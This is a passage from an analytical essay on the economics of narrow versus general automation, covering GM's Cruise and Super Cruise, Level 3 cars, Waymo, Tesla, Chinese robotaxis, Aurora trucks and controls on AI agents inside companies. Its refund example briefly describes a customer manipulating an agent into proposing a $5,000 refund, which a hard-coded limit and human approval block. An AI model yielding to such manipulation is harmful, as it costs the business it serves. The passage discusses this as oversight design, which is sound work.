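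The push for general robots has come mostly from start-ups, university laboratories and companies with money from other businesses, such as Google and Tesla. The firms that earned the most from fixed arms and haul trucks generally joined later, through partnerships. If they had spent heavily on general robots twenty years ago, they would probably have achieved little, because the models that made the recent work possible grew out of research on images and language and needed the graphics chips that gamers had paid for.

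The incumbents also did not have the data that general robots needed. An arm that repeats one weld ten million times produces ten million nearly identical recordings. A model can learn more about handling objects from a few thousand hours of people steering robots through varied tasks. A better criticism is that the incumbents could have paid for such demonstrations earlier. Fanuc's profit would have covered many of them, but until the mid-2010s nobody had good evidence that training on them would work.

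The incumbents' restraint probably had more effect on how quickly general robots reached customers. A start-up with a good model still needs dependable arms, spare parts and technicians who can visit a factory the day something breaks. Fanuc and ABB had all of these, and could have reached thousands of buyers by offering a general model with every arm. Caterpillar had the same advantage in mining but did not automate rival brands' trucks, so customers with mixed fleets had to wait or find another supplier.

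Customers who can rearrange their sites may have reduced the demand for general robots more than any decision by robot makers has. Operators of large mines get most of what they want from a map, a fence and a dispatcher, and carmakers from clamps and a conveyor. These customers buy the most machines, and their spending funds narrower, better-adapted ones, such as EACON's cabless truck. If they could not have changed their sites, they would have had to wait for general machines or pay to develop them.

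But redesigning a site costs money, and small customers cannot spread that cost over enough work. A quarry with four trucks, a rented warehouse and a workshop that makes a new product every month need machines that can work in the place as it is. Caterpillar and Komatsu encountered this need when they ran short of easy projects in large mines, and it pushed them toward systems that depend less on the site. Bresnahan and Gambardella's model predicts this pattern.

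Some places are hard to redesign for automation, however much money is available. A builder cannot put a half-finished house inside a fixed robot cell, and few families would let an engineer rearrange their kitchen around a robot. Narrow automation can spread through mines and factories for a long time without reaching construction or housework, and its success on those sites barely reduces the reward for building a general machine.

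## Carmakers that retreated to driver assistance

Nobody can redesign public roads around a self-driving car either, but carmakers, unlike builders, can sell a system that does much of the driving and leave the customer to supervise. A private car already has an unpaid person in the driving seat, so removing the driver saves the customer only the effort of paying attention, whereas a mining company that removes a driver saves a wage. Several large carmakers settled on driver assistance after spending years on systems that needed less supervision or none.

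### How GM gave up its robotaxis

General Motors (GM) bought control of Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, for $581 million in 2016. Cruise was the first company to charge for robotaxi rides in the city and once had 4,000 employees, as Mathews recounts in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (2024). GM planned for Cruise to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025. Instead, Cruise had more than $10 billion in operating losses and less than $500 million in revenue, according to Michigan Public's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle*.

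On October 2, 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then ran over her and dragged her 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco* reports that the department cited safety concerns and the company's failure to disclose full details of the collision. Cruise grounded its fleet, parted with nearly all its executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. For the next year GM's managers insisted that the robotaxis would soon return.

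GM (2024) announced on December 10 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi development, citing the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. According to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*, finance chief Paul Jacobson told analysts the same day that GM had approached outside investors, but no option served its shareholders, mainly because robotaxis would need a lot more money on top of the $10 billion GM had already invested. He expected the decision to save more than $1 billion a year, over half of what GM was then spending on Cruise. GM planned to buy out Cruise's other shareholders and merge Cruise's engineers with its own team.

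Ford had made a similar choice two years earlier, when it disbanded Argo AI, the self-driving venture it owned with Volkswagen, because it expected no profit for years. GM decided that the return was too distant, though it could have afforded to continue. Its adjusted earnings were $12.7 billion even in 2025, a weaker year than 2024. GM did not cite the accident among its reasons, but the accident had kept Cruise's service off the road for more than a year while Cruise's expenses continued and Waymo, its main rival, moved into new cities.

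### What Super Cruise earns

GM turned instead to Super Cruise, a feature it had been selling for about seven years. Super Cruise steers, accelerates and brakes while a camera checks that the driver is watching the road. The system compares what its sensors detect with a detailed map to work out which lane the car is in. At first it worked only on divided highways, but GM has since added smaller mapped roads with clear lane markings.

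GM's Super Cruise had more than 620,000 subscribers at the end of 2025, up 80% in a year, and brought in about $234 million, according to George's *How General Motors Is Turning Software And Subscriptions Into A Money Machine* (2026). GM expected almost $400 million in 2026. Subscription Insider's *GM Builds a $3 Billion OnStar Business as Vehicle Subscriptions Gain Scale* (2026) reports that Super Cruise added about 70,000 subscribers in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was about 70% higher than a year earlier. GM expects more than 850,000 subscribers by the end of the year.

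These sums are easy to confuse with the much larger ones for OnStar, GM's whole range of connected services, which includes safety features and in-car internet. The $5.4 billion that GM reported for OnStar at the end of 2025 was deferred revenue, or money assigned to services it had yet to provide. OnStar should bring in more than $3 billion in 2026, and Super Cruise would account for at most 13% of that.

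The subscriber count also overstates how many people have decided to pay for the feature. GM includes three years of Super Cruise in the price of an equipped car, and only 30% to 40% of customers then move to a suitable paid plan. If 850,000 customers all reached the end of those three years and the same share subscribed at about $480 a year, they would bring in $122 million to $163 million a year. For now, growth depends on selling new cars with the feature installed.

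Super Cruise probably makes a unit profit. Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that software-related services can earn carmakers margins of 30% to 40%, compared with about 10% on vehicles. At the software margins, Super Cruise would have earned $70 million to $94 million in 2025. That income is useful to GM, but recovering Cruise's losses at that rate would take more than a century.

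### The plan for eyes-off driving

GM still intends to reduce driver supervision. In October 2025 it announced a system that would let drivers look away from the road, starting in 2028 with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV that sells in small numbers. The system would work on highways first and urban roads later, according to Axios' *GM plans "eyes-off" self-driving car system in AI advancement* (2025). A year later GM said it would extend the feature to its pickup trucks and other large SUVs, which sell best and earn it the most, but gave no date.

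GM has begun testing on hundreds of prototype vehicles, and Kothari (2026), in *GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Is Training On '100 Years Of Human Driving'*, reports road tests in California and Michigan. GM also runs simulations that cover about a century of human driving each day. Harber (2026), in *Building trust in eyes-off driving at GM*, describes a "domain-by-domain rollout" in which engineers validate the system in one set of conditions before moving to the next. Harber writes for GM's recruitment marketing, so the article is better evidence of GM's plans than of its progress.

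The slower route has already delayed GM. In 2023, Cruise's cars carried passengers through San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. The 2028 system will be Level 3, which requires a driver on standby, so even if it arrives on schedule, GM's most autonomous product will need more human help than the one it had five years earlier. GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today, and what's next* (2026) gives the date only as "as early as 2028", subject to development and validation.

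### Level 3 systems that few drivers could use

While GM works toward Level 3, other carmakers are withdrawing from it. Stellantis, the owner of Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025 because of high costs, the difficulty of validating the system and limited interest from customers. Mercedes and BMW had already put Level 3 systems on sale, but in 2026 BMW is dropping Personal Pilot from the updated 7 Series, and Mercedes has left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class.

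Mercedes's Drive Pilot reached American customers in 2023. It let drivers look away from the road, but only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, which in practice meant in traffic jams. Buyers paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year to use it, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. In Germany, the early Level 3 systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and worked on approved motorways in good weather at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised Drive Pilot's limit there to 95 km/h.

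A small domain makes each hour of use expensive. Suppose a commuter meets 15 minutes of suitable traffic on each of 250 working days. The American subscription would give the driver 62.5 hours a year to do other things, at $40 an hour before the cost of the hardware. If rain or darkness ruled out half of those days, the price would rise to $80 an hour. A system that worked for an hour each working day would cost $10 an hour for the same fee. Poor sales of Drive Pilot are therefore weak evidence that people don't want to stop supervising their cars.

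Mercedes gave similar reasons. Its spokesman, Tobias Mueller, said the company didn't want to offer a system with little benefit to customers when a much better one was two or three years away. WardsAuto adds that Mercedes faced a separate approval process in each American state. Mercedes also ended its contract with Luminar in 2025 because the supplier had not met the terms. Luminar made Drive Pilot's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, and later declared bankruptcy.

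BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged.

### Less independence, more roads

The systems that Mercedes and BMW now favour need a driver's constant attention but work in far more places.

| System | Who watches the road | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
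| Mercedes Drive Pilot, US | The car | Certain highways in two states, in clear daylight, up to 40 mph |
| Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro | The driver | City streets and highways, with a launch across the US planned for 2026 |
| BMW Motorway Assistant | The driver | Motorways, up to 130 km/h (81 mph) |
| GM Super Cruise | The driver | More than 750,000 miles of mapped roads in the US and Canada |

In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, these carmakers traded autonomy for some generality, though only within driving. A system's automation level and its domain are independent in principle, but liability for accidents links them commercially. According to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable when a Level 3 system is driving, while the driver remains responsible at Level 2.

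Suppose a manufacturer is liable for its system's crashes, and they cost an average of ten cents for every mile the system drives. A customer who covers 5,000 miles a year with the system in charge would cost the manufacturer $500, more than a year of Super Cruise brings in at the monthly rate. Each road added to the system's domain means more miles and more liability, and difficult roads add the most liability. The manufacturer therefore has good reason to allow only easy roads at low speeds. With a supervised system, it can open a road where the software still makes a mistake every few hundred miles, because it relies on the driver to catch the mistake and on the driver's insurance to pay if the driver doesn't.

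Hardware and regulation also favour driver assistance. A Level 3 car has to keep driving safely after a part fails until the person takes over, so it needs duplicate steering, braking and power systems. MB.Drive Assist Pro operates without that full backup. United Nations rules now allow Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h, but each country must write them into its own law, and few besides Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic have done so. Carmakers can introduce approved supervised systems more widely because the driver's legal position doesn't change.

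The extra breadth might help carmakers reduce supervision later. A car that works on many roads meets more of the unusual situations that a driverless car must handle, and its makers can study the moments when drivers take over. GM's customers had driven more than a billion miles with Super Cruise by April 2026, but those miles were on mapped, mostly easy roads, and the software never had to manage without a driver. That experience is better preparation for eyes-off highway driving than for city streets full of pedestrians. GM also collects data from development vehicles with better sensors and simulates rare events, which suggests that its customers' cars do not supply everything it needs.

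### Profits from assistance or losses from autonomy

GM's case is evidence against the idea that carmakers gave up on driverless cars because driver assistance had become so profitable. When GM closed its robotaxi business, Super Cruise had about 344,000 subscribers, judging by the growth reported a year later, and its profit was probably well under $100 million a year. GM was spending about $2 billion on robotaxis. It had also looked for outside investors in that business, which would be odd if it had simply become content with assistance.

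Losses explain the timing better. Cruise had spent eight years in a narrow domain, a few mapped cities, without coming close to a profit. BMW complained about the profitability of Level 3, and Mercedes about how little customers got from it. These firms dropped narrow products that lost money or sold poorly and moved to others that required more of the driver, so none of them stopped at a narrow product because it was profitable.

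Mercedes's continuing work also fits that account. It has moved engineers to a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph, and it is testing a Level 4 robotaxi based on the S-Class on public roads in Abu Dhabi. It is working with Nvidia on the computers and software and with Uber on how a robotaxi service might run. Mercedes plans to reuse MB.Drive Assist Pro's sensors and central computer for Level 3, mainly adding backup steering, braking and power. If it can, the supervised product will have paid for reusable parts. But a trial costs far less than a fleet, and sharing the work with partners limits what Mercedes has at stake. The trials are good evidence that Mercedes wants to keep the option of driverless cars, but they don't show as clearly that it is hurrying to develop them.

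Driver assistance probably doesn't cover the cost of the slower route now. If GM still spends $500 million a year on automated driving, Super Cruise would have covered less than a fifth of that in 2025 and would cover about a third in 2026, even at a 40% margin. Most of the money must come from ordinary cars and trucks, as it did when GM was funding Cruise. Assistance does make the spending easier to defend, because each stage gives GM something to sell. Jacobson told analysts that GM wanted to make use of "revenue opportunities along the way".

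GM's decision diverted people and money from driverless cars to driver assistance, at least within the company. The effect on the field was smaller, because Waymo and others were already expanding. GM's eyes-off team also draws on Cruise's software and its experience from more than 5 million driverless miles, so the more ambitious project supplied technology to the narrower one.

Profits from driver assistance could still slow carmakers in the future, because a firm that already sells a supervised system gains less from replacing it. Suppose customers would pay $1,500 a year for eyes-off driving, and liability would cost the manufacturer $500 of that. A newcomer would have $1,000 a year per customer for hardware and testing. A firm that already collects $480 a year from the same customer for a supervised system, at little running cost, would gain only $520 by switching. It might reasonably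 wait for cheaper hardware, even though the newcomer would go ahead.

Competition can remove that reason to wait. If a rival sells eyes-off driving first, the established firm may lose the $480 anyway, in which case matching the rival is worth the full $1,000. GM already faces this kind of pressure. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, told Reuters that GM would fall further behind Tesla and the Chinese manufacturers without cars it can update like computers.

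## Robotaxis and driverless freight

Waymo and Tesla are both still trying to remove the driver, from opposite starting points. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs cars with nobody at the wheel, but only inside mapped areas that it gradually enlarges. In SAE terms, it keeps its level of automation fixed and widens its domain. Tesla sells a system that drives almost anywhere while the customer supervises, and it is now trying to raise the system's level so that no supervisor is needed.

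### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo invited its first riders in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2017 and offered driverless rides to the public there in 2020 (Waymo, 2022). It now takes new cities through the same stages much faster. Staff first drive the cars around the city while engineers compare the system's performance with a proven baseline and look for local peculiarities. The engineers then refine the software where necessary and check the changes in simulation and on the road (Waymo, *Safe, Routine, Ready*, 2025).

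Once Waymo removes the staff from the driver's seat, it carries its own employees, then people from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app. Waymo took its first invited riders in Dallas in February 2026 and had carried nearly 150,000 people there before it opened the service to everyone in August. Freeways are a separate step, and according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company still had to test its cars on the city's freeways without a driver before it could take passengers on them.

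Waymo moved faster still in San Diego and Tampa. Employees began taking driverless rides there in July 2026, and the first members of the public followed on September 2 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo opened the service to everyone in both cities on October 14 (Waymo, 2026).

Most of what carries over is software. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one foundation model behind three programs: one drives, one simulates traffic, and one checks the driving for mistakes. When the third flags a clumsy manoeuvre in Phoenix, engineers generate better alternatives, train the driving program on them, test the result in simulation and send it to every city in a software update. Waymo says each new city has had fewer local differences to adjust for, though it gives no count.

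An operator entering a new city needs a new map, along with new depots, chargers, cleaners and permits. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that detailed maps speed up testing in a new place and help the car in poor visibility, while its sensors deal with detours and temporary signs. Getting permission can take longer than mapping. California approved Waymo's service in Sacramento and a wider area around Los Angeles and San Francisco only in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*. Waymo hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028.

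### More cities, more empty miles

By late October 2026 Waymo served 15 American cities, up from six metropolitan areas in February. Its service areas vary widely in size. The one in Las Vegas covered 24 square miles, about a tenth of the area Waymo added to five other cities in one week that month.

Rides grew less steadily. Waymo passed 400,000 a week in February and announced 500,000 in late March, but in November it was still saying "more than half a million". FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimates that the true figure was between 550,000 and 700,000, and thinks Waymo is very unlikely to reach its target of a million a week by the end of 2026. The fleet grew from 3,871 cars in June to 4,488 in November.

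California publishes better data. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If FutureSearch's range is right, California accounted for half to two-thirds of Waymo's rides, so the newer cities had yet to add much.

Hubbard also found that cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in California in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Empty miles reduce the profit on each ride. If every mile cost $1 to drive, with or without a rider, an average ride of 4.25 miles would have cost $7.22 at the second-quarter share of empty miles and $8.16 at the third-quarter share. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, or that cars were preparing new territory. If they were preparing new territory, the extra cost is partly spending on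 a wider domain, and it could fall as riders arrive.

A deployment can also narrow after it has widened. On November 5 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and in a separate incident one tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. California had restricted Waymo's freeway driving in May over similar incidents, and restricted it again on November 11. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in only five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

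The regulator withdrew only the newest part of Waymo's operating domain, so its cars kept running on ordinary streets. Cruise had earlier lost its whole service after a single accident. Firms risk less by expanding their domain when regulators treat each extension separately.

### Who pays for the expansion

Alphabet does not publish Waymo's accounts. It reports Waymo within Other Bets, a division that also sells internet services and that lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The loss was $1.43 billion a year earlier, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Waymo is widening its domain while it loses money, so it is not an example of a firm that made narrow driving profitable and then chose whether to go further.

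Waymo may already make a profit on each ride in its older cities. In *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, written for the investment research firm Sacra, Asplund estimates that riders pay about $20 a ride and that Waymo keeps roughly 63% of its San Francisco fares after direct costs. That would be $12.60 a ride. If Waymo doubled from 500,000 to a million rides a week on those terms, it would earn another $82 million a quarter, only 4% of the division's loss.

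Investors are paying for growth well beyond that. In February Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, about 355 times Asplund's estimate of its annual revenue. Waymo said in *Accelerating our global growth* that it was preparing to operate in more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. In October it borrowed another $5 billion. Investors who paid that price would not be satisfied with 15 cities, so the valuation puts pressure on Waymo to keep expanding.

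By Asplund's account, $13 billion of the $16 billion came from Alphabet, which earns most of its income from advertising. That leaves the loan and about $3 billion of outside equity as evidence that a narrow driving service can attract capital for a broader one.

### Tesla and the missing supervisor

Tesla's customers supervise its driving software, called Full Self-Driving, on nearly every kind of road. Asplund estimates that they cover about a billion miles a month with it, roughly 50 times as many as Waymo's cars drive by themselves. Tesla earns subscription revenue from the software while collecting data, and it doesn't need a new depot to serve customers in another town.

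In June 2025 Tesla used the same approach to start a robotaxi service in Austin, with 10 to 12 cars and a supervisor in each. In 2026 it began giving some rides without a supervisor. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the fleet had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and more than a million by September 3. By November the service was in eight cities in Texas, Florida and California, according to *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (闫, 2026).

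Robotaxi companies' published service areas are a poor guide to the service riders get. In October, Tesla expanded its Houston area to roughly 250 square miles with 34 cars to cover it, or about one car for every seven square miles (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*). When Ethan McKanna, a former Tesla employee who tracks robotaxi fleets, tried the service, he couldn't get a pickup at a downtown address inside the area, and the app quoted about 40 minutes for a two-block trip (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'*). McKanna said other companies' maps also include places their cars don't serve.

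On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that Tesla did not say whether the total included supervised driving. Without that information, it is hard to judge how much the total shows about the cars' safety.

Waymo's figures give a rough idea of how many miles it takes to judge a fleet's safety. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 1,026 crashes for human drivers, or 3.8 per million miles, and about 185 for Waymo, or 0.7 per million. Over one million miles, a fleet as safe as human drivers could easily have anywhere from one to eight injury crashes by chance, while a fleet as safe as Waymo's would usually have none, one or two. These ranges overlap,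 so a million miles may not show which kind of fleet Tesla has. Over ten million unsupervised miles, the expected numbers would be about 38 and 7, which are easy to tell apart.

The same benchmark shows why removing the supervisor is hard. At 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, a person drives about 260,000 miles between injury crashes. A Tesla owner who drives 10,000 miles a year would take 26 years to cover that distance, so even several faultless years in one car are weak evidence that it no longer needs watching.

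Waymo calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit". It argues that human supervisors handle situations the software would otherwise have to resolve, so supervised miles leave out much of what a driverless car must learn. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that using a single neural network to turn camera input into steering adds risk (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo runs a separate safety check on the model's plan before the car acts on it.

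Waymo is criticizing a competitor, but the record so far supports its criticism. Tesla has logged billions of supervised miles and still does not have a large driverless service. However, Waymo's cars also still need people. In California in the third quarter, its remote staff helped stopped cars about four times per 100 rides. Tesla also has a cost advantage if its cameras prove sufficient. Asplund estimates Tesla's cost per mile at about $0.81 and Waymo's at $1.40.

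Selling supervised driver assistance to a large base of customers did not stop Tesla from going on to remove the human supervisor. Its shareholders have tied Elon Musk's pay to both businesses, with targets of 10 million subscriptions to supervised driving and a million robotaxis.

### Unit profit in Chinese cities

Two Chinese companies have come closer than Waymo to providing a test of whether profit slows the push toward general autonomy. Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, announced in November 2025 that its newest cars covered their own costs across Guangzhou. At about the same time, the search company Baidu made a similar claim for its Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan.

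These claims come from the companies themselves and concern unit profit in cities that suit them. Pony.ai as a whole was still losing money. But cheap cars make the claims plausible. Asplund puts the price of Baidu's purpose-built robotaxi at $28,000 to $30,000, compared with about $150,000 for each of Waymo's converted Jaguars. Spread over five years, a $30,000 car costs about $16 a day and a $150,000 one about $82.

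Neither company limited itself to the city where it made a unit profit. Pony.ai sold shares in Hong Kong that same month and planned to expand its fleet from about 1,000 cars to more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. Baidu continued to prepare services in the Middle East and Europe. But both had signed foreign partnerships before they announced those profits, so the profits did not start the expansion. Both also had research and overheads left to cover, so a robotaxi company that had covered all its costs would be a better test of whether profit makes companies less inclined to expand.

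### Aurora's freight routes

Freight looks easier than taxi work because a truck can spend nearly all its time on one known highway. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) notes that the industry still spent about ten years on the verge of success, and that many start-ups failed in that time.

Aurora, a Pittsburgh developer, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. It then added night driving, a route to El Paso and, in February 2026, a 1,000-mile run from Fort Worth to Phoenix. Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* reports ten routes, but these join five pairs of cities, so Aurora appears to count each direction separately. The trucks still had a person in the cab in February, though Aurora planned to start running without one in the second quarter.

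Longer routes are worth more to Aurora's customers. American law lets truckers drive for 11 hours before taking 10 hours off, so at 60 mph a lone driver needs almost 27 hours to cover 1,000 miles, while a driverless truck that doesn't stop needs about 17. New routes are also getting cheaper to prepare, since Aurora's software now builds the maps with little or no human help, according to Trucking Dive.

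Aurora had 10 trucks at work in December 2025 and aimed for 200 by the end of 2026. It expects a fleet of that size to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 per truck. Yet it forecast revenue of $14 million to $16 million for 2026, with more than half arriving in the last quarter. If that quarter brings in $8 million, Aurora will have averaged about 80 trucks at work during it, so many of the 200 would have to arrive near the end of the year. Its second-generation trucks did not enter service until late July, when Aurora repeated the target.

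From 2027, Aurora wants customers to buy the trucks and subscribe to its driving system for at least $0.85 a mile, instead of paying more than $2 a mile for the whole service. 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports these prices and a preliminary agreement for 500 trucks with the freight company Hirschbach. At $2 a mile, a truck that brings in $400,000 a year drives 200,000 miles. At $0.85 a mile, the same truck would bring in $170,000. Aurora would then need 4,800 subscribed trucks to match its 2025 loss of $816 million, even if serving them cost nothing.

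Aurora therefore has little opportunity to settle for Texas. It does not expect positive cash flow until 2028. It used $225 million of cash in the second quarter of 2026 and had almost $1.2 billion left, enough for a little over five quarters at that rate. Unless its losses shrink quickly, it will have to persuade investors to cover the gap, mainly by pointing to more routes and customers.

A smaller rival, Kodiak, first did paid work with driverless trucks on private roads in the Texas oilfields. But it is now giving priority to highways, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

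### The next city or a car that drives anywhere

Within a city, each expansion of a robotaxi's service area can be worth more than the last, because a trip must both start and end inside the area. If the area contains half of the places people go, and people travel between places at random, the service can handle a quarter of all trips (0.5 × 0.5). Raising coverage from 50% to 60% adds 11 percentage points to the share of trips it can handle, and raising it from 80% to 90% adds 17. Real trips are mostly local, which weakens the effect, and serving outlying districts may require more driving without passengers.

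Returns fall with each new city because a company opens the most valuable ones first. Suppose a robotaxi company already operates in the 30 largest cities. Another 100 medium-sized cities would each bring in $20 million over five years, after running costs, and 300 small ones would each bring in $2.5 million. The company's gain from expanding further depends on the cost of opening each city.

| Cost of opening each city | Gain from medium-sized cities | Gain from small cities | Total |
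|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | None | Not worth opening | None |
| $5 million | $1.5 billion | Not worth opening | $1.5 billion |
| $1 million | $1.9 billion | $450 million | $2.35 billion |

When opening a city costs $20 million, the company has no reason to open a thirty-first. A car that could drive anywhere, and so needed only $1 million of local preparation per city, would be worth up to $2.35 billion to the company. If ordinary experience had already brought the cost down to $5 million a city, the same car would add only $850 million to what the company could earn by continuing city by city. If the car cost $1.5 billion to develop, it would be a good investment in the first case but not in the second.

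Gradual expansion reduces the reward for a leap to full generality because companies can achieve much of the same result while continuing to advance in smaller steps. A company could end up serving most people in a country without deciding to build a car for every road in it. Waymo's shrinking list of local differences suggests that it is on this path.

Covering the last few roads that a driverless car can't handle is worth much more to a company selling private cars than to a taxi company. A taxi company can decline a trip that leaves its area, but a car owner expects to reach any address. If a car with no steering wheel could handle 99% of its owner's 1,000 trips a year, it would still be unable to make ten of them, and few people would buy it as their only car. Keeping the steering wheel avoids this problem, which is how Tesla can sell partial autonomy to drivers everywhere.

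### Level 5 and uses outside driving

Level 5 remains more a goal than a product with a release date. Tesla comes closest to pursuing it. In 2020 Musk said he was extremely confident that it would arrive very quickly, and Tesla still intends its software to drive privately owned cars wherever they go. Its current robotaxis, however, operate within boundaries, as do those of Waymo, which describes its system as Level 4. Wayve, a London company, trains one model to drive in cities the company has not mapped and plans to sell it to carmakers, beginning with supervised driving.

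For progress toward general AI, reusing driving technology in other fields matters more than reaching Level 5. Tesla says that its Optimus robot shares AI software and computer hardware with its cars, and the Chinese carmaker Xpeng announced in 2025 that one model would run both its cars and its humanoid robots. Sharing technology can save both companies money, but the announcements don't show that training a model on driving makes a robot better at handling objects, which would be stronger evidence of progress toward general AI.

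Waymo's driving technology has more clearly benefited from general AI research than contributed to it. Waymo's engineers used Gemini, Google's general model, to train the part of the driving system that interprets rare scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, that part can use knowledge Gemini acquired outside driving to recommend another route. It is too slow to steer, so a faster system handles the immediate movements. Waymo did not need to fund the general research from its fares.

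## AI agents with limited tasks inside companies

A shop that uses an AI agent for refunds usually pays to use a general model, and those fees, unlike Waymo's fares, may help fund research into general AI. But the shop lets the model do only a small part of what it can.

### How a company limits an agent

Companies can restrict an agent by choosing which tools to connect, such as an order database or a payment system. They can fix the workflow, so that the model decides how to carry out each step but not which steps to take. They can also cap the agent's spending, require a person's approval for some actions, and make it hand difficult cases to staff.

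In a hypothetical shop, a customer writes that an $80 jacket arrived torn. The model labels the message a refund request, and the workflow requires the customer to log in. The model then looks up the order, finds that the jacket arrived 12 days ago, and checks the shop's policy, which allows refunds for damaged goods within 30 days. It requests a photograph, classifies the jacket as torn, and proposes an $80 refund.

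An ordinary program, which the model cannot change, compares the proposal with the price paid, any earlier refunds and a limit of $200. The payment system then sends the money, and the model writes to the customer. If the jacket had cost $350, the program would have sent the proposal to an employee for approval. If the photograph had been unclear or the customer had threatened to sue, an employee would have taken over the conversation. A customer who persuades the model to propose a $5,000 refund gets nothing without an employee's approval, but a customer who sends a convincing fake photograph may still get $80.

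The best limit on refunds the agent can approve without review depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose an employee's review costs $4 and catches every mistake, and the agent wrongly approves 2% of refunds. Reviewing an $80 refund prevents an average loss of only $1.60, so it isn't worth the $4. Review breaks even at $200. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, the shop could raise the limit to $800. The agent would then be more independent, but it would still handle only refunds.

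### What developers reported in 2025

In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with working agents and surveyed 306 people who build them, between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 agents in production or on trial. Of these, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five.

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a test environment separate from live systems, where automated checks examined the agent's work.

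Other teams limited the damage a mistake could do. An agent that investigated software failures could read the company's systems and write a report, but an engineer had to make any repair. About half of the surveyed agents served their company's own employees, who could spot errors before they reached a customer.

The teams chose simple designs mainly because they found it hard to make agents reliable and to check their reliability. Models do not always plan the same task in the same way, and errors became more common as tasks became more complicated. Three-quarters of the teams had no formal set of test questions with known answers. A programmer can run a test within minutes, but a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may be noticed only when a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money. New versions of a model could also break a working agent, so some teams kept the old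 version running alongside the new one.

Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their professional networks and AI events, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates for all companies. The interviews are better evidence of why developers limit agents than of how many developers do so.

### Whether the limits loosened in 2026

Around the start of 2026, people let coding agents work on their own for longer, though mainly in the longest turns. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks the length of each turn, meaning how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at about 45 seconds.

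Users also supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Many had apparently stopped approving every action and were watching for problems instead.

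Users also handed over larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's coding and office agent. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated those hours from the text of the requests, so the figures measure what people asked for, not what Codex completed. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which sells Codex, just as Anthropic sells Claude Code.

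Even in coding, people remained closely involved at some firms. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) describes an agent system that the financial software company Zafin used on two of its own products. Staff had to step in an average of 2.9 times per request.

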